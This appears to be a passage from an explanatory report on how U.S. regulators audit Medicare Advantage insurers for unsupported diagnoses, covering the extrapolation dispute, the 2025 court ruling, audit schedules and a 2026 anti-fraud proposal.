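In January 2023 the agency decided to extrapolate its audit findings for payments from 2018 onwards. It also dropped an adjustment for traditional Medicare, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS finalizes rule on Medicare Advantage risk adjustment data validation* (2023). Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* gives the example of an insurer that receives $1 billion under one contract and would owe $50 million if auditors rejected 5% of the diagnoses in a sample.

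The adjustment matters because traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported diagnoses. Suppose they list 100 people with a disease that adds $5,000 to the cost of care, but 10 of them don't have it. The average added cost across the 100 will be only $4,500. An insurer paid at that rate for 90 real cases and 10 false ones receives $450,000, which equals the added cost of the 90 real cases. If the agency takes back $45,000 for the 10 false ones, the insurer has too little to cover the real ones.

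So insurers have a reasonable argument that an audit can overcorrect. But traditional Medicare's records also leave out many real cases, and as shown earlier, this leads the government to overpay an insurer that records them all. A fair adjustment would have to count both kinds of error, and the result might not favour insurers.

In May 2025 the agency announced plans to audit every contract every year. It had been auditing a fairly small sample. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the agency aimed to finish the audits for 2020 to 2024 by early 2026. Groom Law Group says that the agency had been unable to hire enough medical coders to do the work.

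On 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) explains that Judge Reed O'Connor ruled on the agency's procedure and did not decide whether extrapolation was justified. The dispute over extrapolation was by then 15 years old, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025). Veradigm's *CMS Appeals Court Ruling on Medicare Advantage RADV* points out that some insurers had already repaid extrapolated amounts under the rule.

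The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Court Blocks CMS Ability to Recover Overpayments from Medicare Advantage* urged Congress to write the audit power into law and said the administration could also issue a new rule through the proper procedure. The agency appealed. In a brief of 27 May 2026, the trade body America's Health Insurance Plans (2026) and others argued that the public had never had a chance to comment on the agency's legal reasons for rejecting the adjustment.

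Meanwhile the audits went ahead. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026) describes a January memo in which the agency made some practical concessions to insurers but largely kept its faster schedule. In March the agency published instructions for auditing payments from 2020 and gave insurers from 13 April to 28 August to submit medical records. According to Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), it had not yet decided whether to extrapolate or to recover only the overpayments for sampled members. The two methods could produce very different bills, so an insurer that exaggerated in 2020 still didn't know six years later how much it might have to repay.

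The health department's inspector general carries out separate audits. In September 2026, the office reported that HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin had often exaggerated their members' health needs, leading to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Findings from two plans don't show how common such errors are among insurers in general.

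On 16 November 2026 the agency proposed further changes to its audits as part of a broad rule against fraud. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports an official estimate that the changes could recover an average of $9 billion for each year of payments, about half of the $17 billion. The rule would also require private insurers to report doctors and other providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026).

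The $9 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with recovering money only for sampled members. At $2,000 for each unsupported diagnosis, auditors would have to find 4.5 million a year in individual records. So the agency probably expects to extrapolate or use another method that reaches beyond the sample, and insurers are likely to challenge that again. The proposal is open for comment until 19 January 2027.
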